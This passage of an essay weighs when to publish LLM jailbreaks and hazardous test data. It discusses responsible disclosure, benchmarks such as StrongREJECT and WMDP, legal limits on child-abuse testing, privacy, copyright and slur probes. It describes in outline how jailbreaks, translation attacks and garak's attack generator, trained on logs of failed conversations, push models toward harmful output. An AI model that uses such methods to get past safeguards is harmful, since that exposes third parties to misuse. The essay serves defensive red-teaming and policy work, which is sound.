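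A quick fix may also be a poor one. A provider under public pressure may block only the exact prompt, so that reworded versions still work, or add a filter that refuses many harmless requests. A complete fix may be impossible. Schulhoff and colleagues remark that "you can patch a software bug, but perhaps not a (neural) brain". If they are right, publication can still encourage research into better defences, but a finder can't assume that it will soon make her prompt harmless.

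### Who can test when attacks stay secret?

Large providers can employ people to invent attacks, but a small business with a chatbot usually can't. Derczynski and colleagues note that red teams had depended on researchers to publish their code, and that specialists in language model security were scarce and in high demand. If only providers and their chosen partners have working attacks, everyone else must trust the providers' claims about their models.

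This was also a problem in 1995. A few other tools could scan computers remotely, as SATAN did, but most went to a limited market of corporate and government administrators, according to the Los Angeles Times. Farmer wanted ordinary administrators to have one too.

One objection is that a small company may not need the newest working jailbreaks. It can use a harmless payload to test whether its assistant obeys hidden instructions. For other tests, it could hire a testing service or use attacks that its provider has already fixed. It also can't retrain a hosted model, so it may learn from a successful jailbreak only that it should complain to the provider.

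The objection is right about some tests, but the bakery could still add its own filter, limit what the chatbot can look up, or move to another provider. Old attacks are a poor guide to this choice because providers may have trained their models against them. If new attacks are restricted to approved testers, somebody must check each applicant, and a small company may be unable to prove that it is trustworthy. Ransbotham and Mitra also point out in their LSE article that people are hard to divide into good and bad, and that information rarely stays secret once some people have it.

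Publication helps small companies that run scanners, because they can prepare for the new attack, but those that don't will face more people who know how to use it. A small company with no security staff may therefore be worse off after a release meant to help companies like it. Maintainers can reduce this problem by publishing a filter or clear advice with the probe, so that a company can protect itself without running a scan.

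### Where the comparison with software fails

In the study by Mitra and Ransbotham, defenders at hundreds of firms could respond to news of a flaw by installing a patch or blocking suspicious traffic. When a user jailbreaks a hosted model, the provider is often the only party that can respond. The people most at risk may be strangers, such as recipients of fraudulent messages written by the model, and publishing the prompt doesn't help them defend themselves. Prompt injection is more like the flaws in the study, because an application's builder can often limit it.

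The effects of publishing a jailbreak are also harder to measure. An attack on a company's network may set off an alert there, but a jailbreak takes place in a chat that usually only the provider can examine, or on the attacker's own computer if the model is open-weight. Outside researchers therefore can't easily repeat the software studies for jailbreaks, although providers could do so with their own logs.

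Jailbreaks usually work as written, unlike many software exploits, so publishing them early is more dangerous than the software studies suggest. The danger may pass sooner, though, because providers can update a hosted model for everyone at once.

Jailbreaks can also become more harmful with age. An exploit for an old program matters less as people stop using it, but an attack wrapper that still works on a newer, more capable model may produce more dangerous answers than it did when it was first published. Providers can prevent this by testing new models against old public attacks, which is one of the better reasons to keep a shared collection of them.

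### Estimating the marginal risk of one jailbreak

A finder can combine some of these considerations in a rough estimate:

expected successful misuses = N × s × q

Here N is the number of people who would try to misuse the model, s is the share of them who lack an equally good public attack, and q is the chance that one of them succeeds with the new attack. A public attack that needs much more skill or effort does not count as equally good.

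Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 people would try to misuse a model over the next two months, and that each would succeed with probability 0.2 before a fix. If nearly all of them already have an equally good attack, so that *s* is 0.05, publication leads to 200 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 2 successful misuses. If most of them don't, and *s* is 0.8, it leads to 32 successful misuses. The prompt is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what was already public.

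To decide whether to publish, the finder must also consider how serious each misuse is and how much harm publication would prevent. Suppose that a mild misuse, such as an abusive message, does one unit of harm, and that publication would prevent 20 units, 15 because the provider fixes the flaw sooner and 5 because companies test their applications and add filters.

| Situation | Added harm if *s* = 0.05 | Added harm if *s* = 0.8 | Harm prevented |
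|---|---|---|---|
| Mild misuse, published before a fix | 2 | 32 | 20 |
| Serious misuse (100 units each), published before a fix | 200 | 3,200 | 20 |
| Mild misuse, published after a fix that lowers *q* to 0.02 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 5 |
| Mild misuse, no fix possible | 2 | 32 | 5 |

When misuse before a fix is mild, the finder should publish if *s* is 0.05 but not if it is 0.8. The two sides balance when *s* is 0.5.

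When the misuse is serious, publication does more harm than good in both columns of the table. The harm exceeds the benefit even if only two of the 200 people lack an equally good attack, because each of those two has a 0.2 chance of causing 100 units of harm, while the benefit is assumed to stay at 20 units. The benefit would also grow if publication prevented misuses as serious as the ones it caused. But a company that tests its chatbot mainly protects that chatbot, and the worst misuse of a jailbreak may happen elsewhere.

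Waiting for a fix removes most of the danger of publication, along with the 15 units of benefit from a faster fix. Publishing the mild attack is then worthwhile even if *s* is 0.8. The serious attack would still cause 20 or 320 units of harm after the fix, against a benefit of 5, so the finder should continue to withhold it.

If no fix is possible, as with old copies of an open-weight model, publication again brings no benefit from a faster fix, but the attack keeps working. In this case, publication does more harm than good if *s* is above 0.125, a much stricter limit than 0.5. If another 200 people try the attack every two months and the filters keep preventing 5 units of harm in each period, a year brings 12 units of harm when *s* is 0.05 and 192 when it is 0.8, against 30 units of benefit.

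Real finders will have to guess most of these numbers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models, so some would-be misusers have serious aims, but there is no public count of them. Finders may also underestimate *s*, since they know far more public attacks than most people do. It makes sense to try several values and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the finder can wait and publish later, but she can't take back a prompt that others have copied.

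## Test prompts that ask for dangerous knowledge

Some payloads are questions about poisons, pathogens or weapons, and a reader can learn from them even if no model answers them. Maintainers therefore need to consider what each question and stored answer would reveal to someone who only read the file.

### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition covers only true information, so a model's confident but wrong instructions for making a poison are not an information hazard, although they might still injure whoever follows them.

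Bostrom describes several ways information can be hazardous. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop without being given the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing out something particularly effective, even if it is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many options and must search for an effective one, so an experts' list shortens the search even if every item on it is in a library.

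A benchmark of dangerous questions measures models better when its writers are good at choosing what matters, but an attacker can also learn more from it. This complicates the argument that repeating public facts adds no risk.

Bostrom also warns that clumsy secrecy can backfire because people may see an attempt to hide an idea as a sign of its value. A maintainer who deletes a question and publicly explains why it was so dangerous makes this mistake, especially if the question is still in the project's version history. A bland public note and a private message to the projects that copied the question would attract less attention.

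Bostrom's paper lists these harms but does not estimate how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of open information. It can help a maintainer notice a harm that publishing could cause, but the maintainer still has to estimate how large that harm would be.

### Questions, replies and reference answers

People who argue about "dangerous test data" often mean different things by the term. Suppose a scanner tests whether a model will help someone make velmarin, a fictional plant poison. The table lists four kinds of text about velmarin that the scanner might ship or produce, from least to most hazardous.

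| Text | Invented example | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| A question that names the danger | "How do I make velmarin?" | That velmarin exists |
| A question whose detail teaches something | "Why must you dry velmarin seeds before pressing them?" | Which part of the plant to use, and two of the steps |
| A model's reply | A page of instructions, some of them wrong | Possibly the whole method, but not which parts to trust |
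| A reference answer or marking guide | An expert's list of the steps, with common mistakes | The whole method, already checked |

A question that only names a danger reveals little, because anyone likely to misuse the answer probably already knows enough to ask it. A long list of such questions can still be an attention hazard.

A detailed question can contain much of its own answer. Writers may give this information away without meaning to, because precise questions are easier to grade and harder for a model to answer with generalities. A reviewer can check for this by listing everything a newcomer would learn from the question.

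A model's reply may contain more information than the question, but the reader has to work out which parts are right, and testing a poison by trial and error is slow and dangerous. A reference answer is worse because an expert has already checked it. A marking guide can be worse still if it lists the mistakes that lose marks, since a beginner would otherwise need an expert to point them out.

This ranking applies only to texts that cover the same subject in the same detail. A strong model's ten-page reply could be more hazardous than a one-line reference answer, and a reference answer to a mild question may be harmless. Maintainers should also judge a question together with its answer if they publish both. A reader learns nothing from the letter C alone, but can use it with the multiple-choice question to identify which of four statements is true.

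### StrongREJECT's one-hour rule

Souly and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to publish the questions in their benchmark, StrongREJECT, together with models' replies. They used questions that were already public or that reflected the kind of harmful material a layperson could find on the web in under an hour. They set a similar limit for answers, so that a non-expert with access to Google would need no more than an hour to write one that earned full marks. If a jailbroken model's reply contains nothing more than this, publishing it should do little harm.

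They wrote 221 of the 313 questions themselves and took the other 92 from seven earlier collections, which contained 1,311 questions in total. They dropped questions that were duplicates, that models readily answered, or that nobody could answer properly. In a final check by hand, they also rejected any whose answers would reveal dangerous information that was proprietary or obscure. One of the earlier collections asked for classified information about nuclear weapons. Researchers without access to that information cannot mark the reply, so such a question is a poor test as well as a worrying one.

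The rule is easy to understand, and contributors can apply it without seeing anything secret. However, it is applied to each question separately. If each of the 313 answers takes an hour to find, publishing them all could save a reader 313 hours, or almost eight weeks of full-time work. This matters little for StrongREJECT, because its questions range from fake news to illegal drugs and nobody is likely to need all the answers. It would matter more for 30 questions that followed a single weapon from buying the materials to using it. Each fact might be easy to find, but choosing the facts and putting them in order could take an expert. Maintainers can address this by applying the one-hour limit to all the questions on a subject together.

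The rule also excludes questions that only an expert could answer. This makes the dataset safer, but StrongREJECT then can't show whether a model would give a beginner an expert's help. Other evaluations now focus on this. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) write in *2025 in Review* that SecureBio, which studies biological risks from AI, is building tools to test whether a model meaningfully expands harmful capabilities, as well as whether it knows biology.

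Full marks do not guarantee a correct answer either, because StrongREJECT's judge rates only how specific and convincing a reply is, without comparing it with a reference answer. A layperson could perhaps write a specific, convincing but wrong answer within an hour. A capable model could get the same score with a correct answer, which would teach readers something the layperson's search had not found. The rule is therefore more reliable on subjects where a layperson can check the facts, and Souly and colleagues did choose questions with verifiable answers.

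The information a person can find in an hour also changes over time. Souly and colleagues compared publication with a world in which "Google and ChatGPT still exist". As chatbots get better at research, a layperson can find more in an hour, so the same rule will allow more dangerous questions each year. Information can also become harder to find. If a website removes instructions for making an explosive, a copy in a scanner may become the easiest one to find.

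Repeating a fact arguably adds less risk once the fact has become easier to find. This argument is fair when the fact is on an ordinary web page, but less convincing when people can get it only by jailbreaking a chatbot, because maintainers would then be using a safeguard's failure to justify publishing what the safeguard is meant to hold back. Contributors should record the date of their search and the tools they used, and maintainers should repeat the search from time to time.

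### What the builders of WMDP withheld

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) covers more specialised knowledge than StrongREJECT. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published roughly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions, which cost more than $200,000 to develop, were meant to measure hazardous knowledge in models and to test unlearning, which alters a trained model to remove its knowledge of a subject.

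Li and colleagues divided knowledge into three levels. They considered general knowledge, such as what mitochondria do, safe and worth preserving in models. They considered instructions for making a weapon too dangerous to include in WMDP. Its questions come from the middle level, which covers specialist knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of the dangerous material. Making the weapon would probably be difficult without this knowledge, but it also requires a good deal more.

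Domain experts flagged any question they thought contained sensitive information, and the team removed it immediately. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two further experts checked every question in those subjects. Outside lawyers helped assess whether publication would comply with US export controls, which cover some technical information as well as goods. Li and colleagues left some areas of biology out of the benchmark and limited its coverage of the release of pandemic pathogens.

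Several reviewers will catch more hazardous questions than one, provided that a single objection is enough to remove a question. If each reviewer independently notices 70 per cent of the hazardous questions, one reviewer would miss 30 in every 100, while three would miss about 3. The improvement would be smaller in practice because people with the same training tend to overlook the same things. A scanner project without a biologist among its reviewers may not notice hazardous biology questions at all.

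Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions because they contained sensitive information, but kept them as a private test set. They used them to check whether the public questions were a good proxy for more hazardous knowledge. Two open-weight models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored about the same on the public and private questions, both before and after unlearning. On the public biology questions, unlearning cut Yi-34B's score from 76.3 per cent to 30.9 per cent, close to the 25 per cent it would get by guessing.

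This is encouraging for anyone who would rather not publish the most dangerous questions, but it is only a rough check. With 122 questions, a score of about 76 per cent has a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points. Two models, both now old, are also too few to show that the public and private scores will stay close for other models.

WMDP's multiple-choice format makes a model's replies safe to log, because each reply is a single letter that conveys no dangerous knowledge by itself. Most of the hazard is in the published questions and answer key. However, WMDP cannot test a filter on a model's output. According to *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), a single letter contains no useful information for telling a harmful output from a benign one.

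Li and colleagues also caution that a model with a high score isn't necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a plan. A low score is more informative, since a model that lacks the basic knowledge probably can't help much with a weapon.

### Why some biology tests are restricted

The Virology Capabilities Test is a restricted dataset, unlike WMDP. Removing hazardous material from a restricted test still reduces risk, because the files can leak and the staff who run the test also read them. However, a test without this material measures the most dangerous knowledge only indirectly, as WMDP does.

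Li and colleagues object to private evaluations because they limit research into measuring and reducing misuse. Outsiders can't check whether the questions are any good, and researchers who want to develop an unlearning method have nothing to test it on. This is a strong reason to publish questions that many researchers need for their experiments. It is weaker for a test whose main purpose is to tell a developer whether a model knows too much, because far fewer people need to run it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, covers biological weapons in its safety chapter. Beam is an open-weight model that Reflection AI cannot recall after release, so the company needs the results before then. (A later section compares ways of restricting access.)

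An open-source scanner can follow WMDP's example and include questions about precursors to dangerous knowledge, if qualified people have checked the questions. It should not present the results as a measure of whether a model gives expert help with weapons. A model that refuses every mild question about germs might still answer a virologist's question about a failed experiment, which may not look dangerous.

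### Treating a scan's results as test data

garak's hit log is especially sensitive when a scan asks about dangerous subjects. Because garak sends each prompt several times by default, the log may contain several replies to the same question, and a reader has some reason to trust the points on which they agree. The detector has also taken out the refusals. A reader of the log can therefore skip some of the checking that makes an ordinary reply less useful than a reference answer.

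Bostrom describes a similar problem in military research. A country that develops a better weapon also produces information that its enemies can steal and use against it. A company that scans its model for dangerous knowledge takes the same kind of risk if it doesn't protect the results.

A reply in a log can stay dangerous longer than the prompt that produced it. Souly and colleagues argue that publishing a jailbreak is riskier than publishing a reply to one of their questions, because a jailbreak can unlock answers to any question. This is right for mild questions, but on a subject like velmarin the reply may be the bigger problem, because its instructions will still work after the provider fixes the jailbreak. The end of an embargo may therefore justify publishing the prompt, but not the reply.

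Logs can also help produce new attacks. Derczynski and colleagues trained garak's attack generator on conversations in which a model had failed. They split these conversations into pairs, each containing a message from the target model and the attacker's reply. From these pairs, the generator learns to reply in ways that push a target towards failure. garak stores successful exchanges from its scans on the user's machine, and the user can retrain the generator on them.

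Someone who shares a large collection of these logs is therefore sharing training data for an attacker as well as a list of old attacks. Removing the model's replies makes the collection much less useful for training, which needs both the prompt and the reply, but the prompts still work as attacks on their own. The risk from a single log is probably small, but it would grow if many organisations pooled theirs.

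For probes about dangerous subjects, users should also switch off garak's optional automatic uploads to the AI Vulnerability Database and write the reports by hand.

Most bug tickets need very little of the log. If garak crashes, the maintainers need its version number, the configuration, the name of the probe and the error message. They can often reproduce the crash with a dummy generator instead of a real model. If a user thinks a failure rate is wrong, the number of tries and successes is a good start.

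Reporting that a detector has misjudged a reply is harder, because the reply itself is the evidence. The user can often write a harmless reply that causes the same mistake. For example, if a detector treats every apology as a refusal, a plum-cake recipe that begins with "I'm sorry this is so long" will demonstrate the problem. If only the original reply reproduces the mistake, the user should send it to a maintainer privately. Public bug trackers often e-mail new tickets to subscribers, so deleting the text later would not remove every copy.

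If a judge runs on another company's servers, the scanner has to send it both the question and the reply, which creates one more copy of each. Souly and colleagues offer a version of their judge that runs on the tester's own hardware. Compared with human ratings, its average error was 0.084 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.077 for the hosted version. This small loss of accuracy seems well worth accepting for dangerous subjects.

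### What a detector misses without reference answers

Leaving out reference answers makes a scanner safer to publish. However, without them, a detector can usually determine whether a model complied with a request, but not whether its answer was correct.

Yong and colleagues reported that a translation attack succeeded against GPT-4 43 per cent of the time, and illustrated this with the beginning of a reply that appeared to explain how to make a bomb. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attack, the replies began in much the same way but then gave only vague advice about planning, gathering materials and testing. A detector that looked for refusals would have counted each of these replies as a dangerous failure.

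Counting useless replies can also put models in the wrong order. Suppose that two models each receive 1,000 dangerous questions. The figures are invented.

| | Questions answered | Correct answers | Failure rate by compliance | Share of questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 300 | 60 | 30% | 6% |
| Model B | 100 | 90 | 10% | 9% |

A detector that measures compliance makes Model A look three times as dangerous as Model B, even though Model B gives out more correct information.

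A better judge can solve part of this problem. On average, Souly and colleagues' hosted judge scored replies only 0.012 higher than humans did, while a judge that only checked whether the model had refused scored them 0.354 higher. But the humans were five labellers hired through a data-labelling company, rating replies to questions that a layperson could check. On expert-level biology, a layperson and a language model might both accept the same confident mistake. The judge is therefore least reliable on the subjects where a correct answer would do the most harm.

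A tester could instead measure compliance and knowledge separately and multiply the results. Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests, which leaves a compliance rate of 11.1 per cent. If Beam also answered 60 per cent of related multiple-choice questions correctly (an invented figure), the tester would estimate that it answers about 6.7 per cent of harmful requests correctly. This assumes that Beam is as accurate on the harmful requests it answers as on the multiple-choice questions. The true figure is probably lower, because open-ended instructions are harder to get right than multiple-choice questions and jailbreaks tend to make answers worse.

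For many users, however, compliance is the right thing to measure. A bakery does not want its chatbot to explain how to make a poison, whether or not the explanation is correct. Measuring compliance is also cautious, because a model has to comply before it can give a correct answer. But it can cause false alarms, and a company that reacts to all of them may end up with a chatbot that refuses harmless questions.

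Open-source scanners can omit reference answers on dangerous subjects without losing much usefulness, as long as their reports label the result a compliance rate. A developer who needs to know whether a model could really help someone make a weapon must use a restricted test or ask experts to read the replies.

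## Test data that is illegal, personal, copyrighted or abusive

Some test data can do harm or break the law even if nobody learns anything from it, unlike a question about a poison, which is hazardous because of what a reader can learn. Copying an image of child abuse wrongs the child each time, and a real customer's address exposes the customer even in a test file. Leaving out the reference answers does not solve this. The law settles nearly every question about child sexual abuse material but very few about slurs, so maintainers have to use their own judgement about those.

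### Why testing for child abuse images can be a crime

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) includes model-generated images. According to the UK Government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, these images often show real children, including victims of earlier abuse and children the offender knows, and offenders use them for grooming and blackmail. In one case, a web page linked to image models tuned to the likenesses of 128 named victims.

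Making, possessing and distributing CSAM are all crimes, so the law affects testers too, and their legal risk is greatest when a test finds a real problem. To find out whether an image model will produce this material, a tester has to ask for it. If the model complies, she has made an illegal image and possesses it before she has seen it. If her scanner then sends the image to a judge model on another company's servers, she may have distributed it as well.

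In England and Wales, someone charged with possessing an indecent photograph of a child can try to prove they had a legitimate reason. That defence does not cover making such a photograph, for which the exceptions are narrower. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, slightly overstates the law when it describes creating or possessing CSAM as illegal in all contexts. It is right, however, that developers have had to rely on indirect tests.

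US law is less settled, and Lawfare notes that computer-generated images raise statutory and constitutional questions. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that only appeared to show children, because it also covered images that were not obscene and involved no real child. Federal law still covers altered images of identifiable children and generated images that a viewer could not tell from photographs of real children. A tester cannot know in advance whether a model will return an image the law covers. Federal law provides a defence to possession for people who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed or reported them, but a scanner that sends each prompt ten times could exceed that limit with a single prompt.

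Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University who has analysed the law on computer-generated abuse images, wants Congress to protect testers. In a January 2026 New York Times article, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, she argued that current laws do not distinguish well-intentioned testers from malicious users, which frightens companies away from testing. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports that Arkansas and some other states exempt adversarial testing from their own laws, but a state cannot exempt anyone from federal law.

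Pfefferkorn prefers a narrow safe harbour in federal law. The Department of Justice could also publish a letter promising not to prosecute good-faith testers, much as it did for security research in 2022, or the president could issue an order, but a later administration could withdraw either one. Companies could make private agreements with the department, but Pfefferkorn doubts this would work for more than a few of them.

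Offenders might pose as testers, so Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors. This would exclude volunteers who work on an open-source scanner, along with many independent researchers. The exclusion seems reasonable for CSAM, because anyone can download a scanner and call themselves a tester.

Scanners mostly send text to language models, which carries less legal risk than testing image models. US federal law on child pornography covers visual material, though prosecutors can sometimes use obscenity law against text. In the UK, it is an offence to possess an item that contains advice about sexually abusing children. If a probe checks whether a chatbot gives such advice and the chatbot does, the scanner would save the advice to its hit log, so UK testers need to consider the possession offence even if they test only text models.

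### The UK scheme for authorised testing

The UK has started to create a legal protection for testers, which the government proposed in November 2025. In a House of Lords debate that month, a speaker warned that testers could be prosecuted over illegal images they created during testing (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force on 29 June 2026, allow ministers to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence.

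However, the sections do not protect anyone until ministers make those regulations, with Parliament's approval, and authorise particular testers. There appear to be no regulations yet, so a developer who generated an illegal image in a test today would take much the same legal risk as before.

The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which collects reports of abuse images, as possible testers. AISI expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations. Under the UK Government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), ministers could attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw an authorisation. They could also make it an offence, punishable by a fine, to break the conditions. AISI and the Home Office plan to consult experts on how to prevent leaks and protect the wellbeing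 of the people doing the testing.

The Act covers more than images of children. It allows ministers to provide a defence to offences involving extreme pornography, intimate images of adults, obscene publications and written advice about child abuse, so the scheme could eventually cover tests of language models.

The defence would still be of little use to an open-source project, because it protects only authorised people, who cannot extend it to everyone who downloads their software. If a charity with permission to test published its most effective prompts in a scanner, users without permission could commit an offence by running them.

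Publishing the prompts could itself become an offence. Section 72 of the Act would make it a crime in England and Wales to make, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning a thing made or adapted to create such images or help create them. A "thing" includes a program and "information in electronic form". On a plain reading, this could include a jailbreak written specifically to get abuse images from a model, though probably not a general jailbreak that someone else misuses that way. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. If an unincorporated association commits the offence, anyone who helps manage it and consented to the offence is also guilty, which could affect the maintainers of a volunteer project.

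Section 72 was not yet in force in August 2026, and no court has interpreted it. The UK Government has said it wants to catch offenders who optimise models to produce abuse images, not AI developers. But a court will apply the words of the Act, and it would be unwise to publish a probe that might fall within them.

### What a project can still test

Thorn, a non-profit that develops technology to protect children, has suggested an indirect test. If an image model can produce both children and nude adults, testers should assume that it can combine them. This is a sensible warning, but a model that fails to produce one of them is not necessarily safe. Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University told Mithani about preliminary research in which her team removed about 94 per cent of the training images for one concept, such as children. The model could still combine concepts to produce a child wearing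 glasses.

Organisations can also work with a partner that has permission to handle the material. Thorn does this when its own models perform badly, but its engineers have to wait for feedback from people who are allowed to review the images. Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* advises companies to imitate real offenders while staying within the law. These aims conflict for CSAM, so public tests will be less realistic than real attacks.

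A scanner for language models can send a plain request that names the forbidden category without describing a child or an act. It can limit the reply to a few words, record whether the model refused, and discard the rest. This test would miss a model that refuses at first and then complies, but it would show whether the most basic safeguard is present. Testers should not use it with an image generator, or with a tool that rewrites a request after each refusal, because such a tool could itself write increasingly explicit text.

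### LAION-5B and lists of links

A dataset can cause legal trouble even if it contains only links to images. LAION-5B, from the German non-profit LAION, listed the web addresses and captions of about 5.85 billion images, and developers used it to train image models. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 3,226 entries appeared to point to child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and outside organisations confirmed more than 1,000 of them. Anyone who had downloaded the images from the full list had probably collected illegal ones without knowing it. Stanford Law School's *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM* includes a discussion with Thiel and Pfefferkorn.

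Thiel's figures work out to about one suspect entry in 1.8 million. A reviewer who opened 10,000 entries at random would have had roughly a 1 in 180 chance of finding one, so an ordinary spot check would almost certainly have missed the problem. The reviewer would also have risked viewing illegal material. Thiel's team instead compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse material, which let them find matches without looking at the images.

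LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version in August 2024, but it could not recall the copies other people already had. A scanner project that fetches images from a list of URLs faces a similar problem on a smaller scale, and a website's owner can also change what a URL leads to after a contributor has checked it. Shipping a few reviewed images is safer than shipping a long list of links.

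### Personal data and invented persons

Some scanner tests check whether a model repeats private details from its training data, or whether an application leaks data it looks up during a conversation. If the reference answer is a real person's address, the test file exposes the person the test is supposed to protect.

Collections of real users' prompts are harder to check. Testers value them because people ask for things no researcher would think of, but people also paste in CVs, medical letters and messages from relatives. If a mother asks a chatbot about her son's illness, her son hasn't agreed to let researchers use the conversation, even if she has.

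The EU and UK versions of the General Data Protection Regulation apply to any information about an identifiable person. Anyone who publishes such information needs a lawful basis and must meet a further condition for sensitive categories such as health, religion and ethnicity. Replacing names with codes is often not enough, because other details may still identify the person. The Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that the UK regulator has updated its guidance on these categories to reflect a 2025 change in the law, so advice a project took a few years ago may be out of date.

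The US has no general federal privacy law, only federal laws for particular fields such as health care, and California's privacy law mainly applies to larger businesses. A volunteer in the US may therefore be free to publish a collection that a volunteer in Germany could not. The people in the conversations would suffer the same harm either way, and a European user who downloads and republishes the file would have to follow European law.

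Automatic filters can remove many private details, but some will remain in a large collection. If 2 per cent of 100,000 conversations contain private details and a filter catches 95 per cent of those, the published collection would still expose people in 100 conversations.

For most tests of applications, an invented person is better than a real one. The bakery can add a fictional customer, Oda Brindlemark, to a test copy of its database and give her a random eight-digit order number. The tester logs in as someone else and asks for Oda's order. If the chatbot gives the right number, it almost certainly read it from the database, since the chance of guessing it was one in 100 million. A real customer's address would be weaker evidence, because the model might have learned it elsewhere.

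Invented personal details should look realistic, because a filter that would stop a real phone number may ignore an unrealistic fake. They also should not happen to belong to anyone. The UK and the US both set aside phone numbers for use in fiction, and the domain example.com is reserved for use in examples.

Invented people are less useful for testing what a finished model has memorised, because they were not in its training data. Only the developer can plant fictional records in that data and look for them later. An outside tester could search for their own details or those of volunteers, but not finding these details would show little if they were never in the training data.

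Requests for sexual images of real adults need particular care. UK ministers have the power to give authorised testers a defence to certain offences, including asking someone to create a fake intimate image of an adult. It is unclear how that offence applies to a prompt sent to a model, but a project has no good reason to put a real person's name in such a prompt.

### Tests that use excerpts from books

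Outside testers can also study memorisation with text that is not private, such as novels. garak applies its missing-name test to a short passage about a character. The passage should contain no other names that would give away the answer. Another kind of test gives the model the beginning of a passage and checks how closely its continuation matches the book.

Both tests need excerpts. Part of each excerpt goes in the prompt to identify the passage, and the scanner checks the model's answer against the rest. Asking "Have you read this novel?" would not work, because a model can answer yes or no regardless of whether the novel was in its training data.

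If a model could get one name in 20 right by guessing, and it gets 12 right, it has very probably seen the book or many quotations from it. But it may still be unable to reproduce a whole page. A long, exact continuation is much better evidence that it can, though testing for one requires the project to publish more of the author's text.

Authors and publishers could lose sales if a model reproduces whole chapters, but a small set of test excerpts is unlikely to reduce sales. Twenty 50-word passages total 1,000 words, or 1.25 per cent of an 80,000-word novel, and nobody would read them instead of the book. The excerpts might even help the author, since the test can provide evidence that a developer used the novel without permission. The risk to sales would grow if many contributors added different passages from the same book.

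Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a project may distribute excerpts from copyrighted novels. US courts decide whether a use is "fair" by considering its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. A project could argue that it copies very little, for research, and does not compete with the book. A publisher could answer that novels receive strong protection, that a company such as NVIDIA benefits commercially from its scanner, and that there is now a market for licensing text to AI companies.

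UK law is narrower, with separate exceptions for purposes such as quotation and non-commercial research. The project could call its excerpts quotations, name each author and use no more text than the test needs. A publisher might reply that a scanner does not quote a passage if it neither discusses it nor shows it to a reader. Keeping excerpts short may not be enough, because the EU's highest court held in 2009 that an 11-word extract could be protected if it expressed the author's own creative choices.

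Courts also disagree about the legal effect of a model memorising a work. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. The same month, the High Court in London held that an image model was not itself an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. The cases involved different works and laws, but they show that a positive test for memorisation does not settle whether the developer infringed copyright.

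The US also forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office*, the US Copyright Office clarified that methods used in research on AI trustworthiness do not violate this ban. That helps someone who probes a model, but it does not permit a project to distribute part of a novel.

A project can avoid most of these disputes by using books that are out of copyright, though copyright expires at different times in different countries. A novel published in 1925 by an author who died in 1960 is free to use in the US, but its UK copyright lasts until the end of 2030. Old classics appear on so many websites that models tend to memorize them unusually well, so tests on them will probably overstate how much of a recent novel a model has memorized. For newer books, the project can ship the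 code and let users add passages from their own copies.

Projects that include excerpts from novels should state that the scanner's open-source licence does not apply to the excerpts. Otherwise a user might assume that the Apache or MIT licence covers this text as well as the code.

### Slurs and reclaimed words

Slurs are much easier to distribute legally. The US Constitution protects most abusive speech, with exceptions such as threats and incitement to violence. The UK forbids abusive material that is intended or likely to stir up racial hatred, but a list of words for testing software is very unlikely to do that. A large collection of persuasive racist messages would be riskier, and the planned UK defence for testers does not cover the racial hatred offences.

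Slurs in test data mostly harm the people who have to read them. A contributor who opens a file to fix a formatting error may find dozens of insults aimed at a group she belongs to. This is a reason to limit where slurs appear, even though they are common in books and online.

garak has a probe that gives a model some text ending partway through an ethnic slur and checks whether the model finishes the word. Some of the text comes from example sentences on Urban Dictionary, a website where users define slang. The default version has 80 slurs and contexts, and a larger set is switched off unless the user chooses it. The developers picked the 80 because the language models they tested were likely to complete them. This helps a tester find failures with few prompts, but the resulting failure rate will probably be higher than the rate for the full set, and it reveals little about how often the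 model would use a slur in ordinary conversation.

The probe also includes reclaimed slurs, which members of the insulted group have started using for themselves. Suppose "cragling" is an insult for people from the fictional town of Harrow Crag, whose football supporters now proudly call themselves the Craglings. If a model completes the word in one of their songs, the probe counts a failure, just as it would if the model completed it in a rival supporter's taunt.

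This may not matter for the bakery, whose chatbot has little reason to use the word, but it matters a lot for a library or a support group. A chatbot that can never say "cragling" could not help a resident write about her own town or report abuse she had received. Anyone reading the hit log should therefore check who is speaking and whether the sentence is hostile. Maintainers could help by labelling the contexts, preferably with advice from people in the groups concerned, who may disagree about a word.

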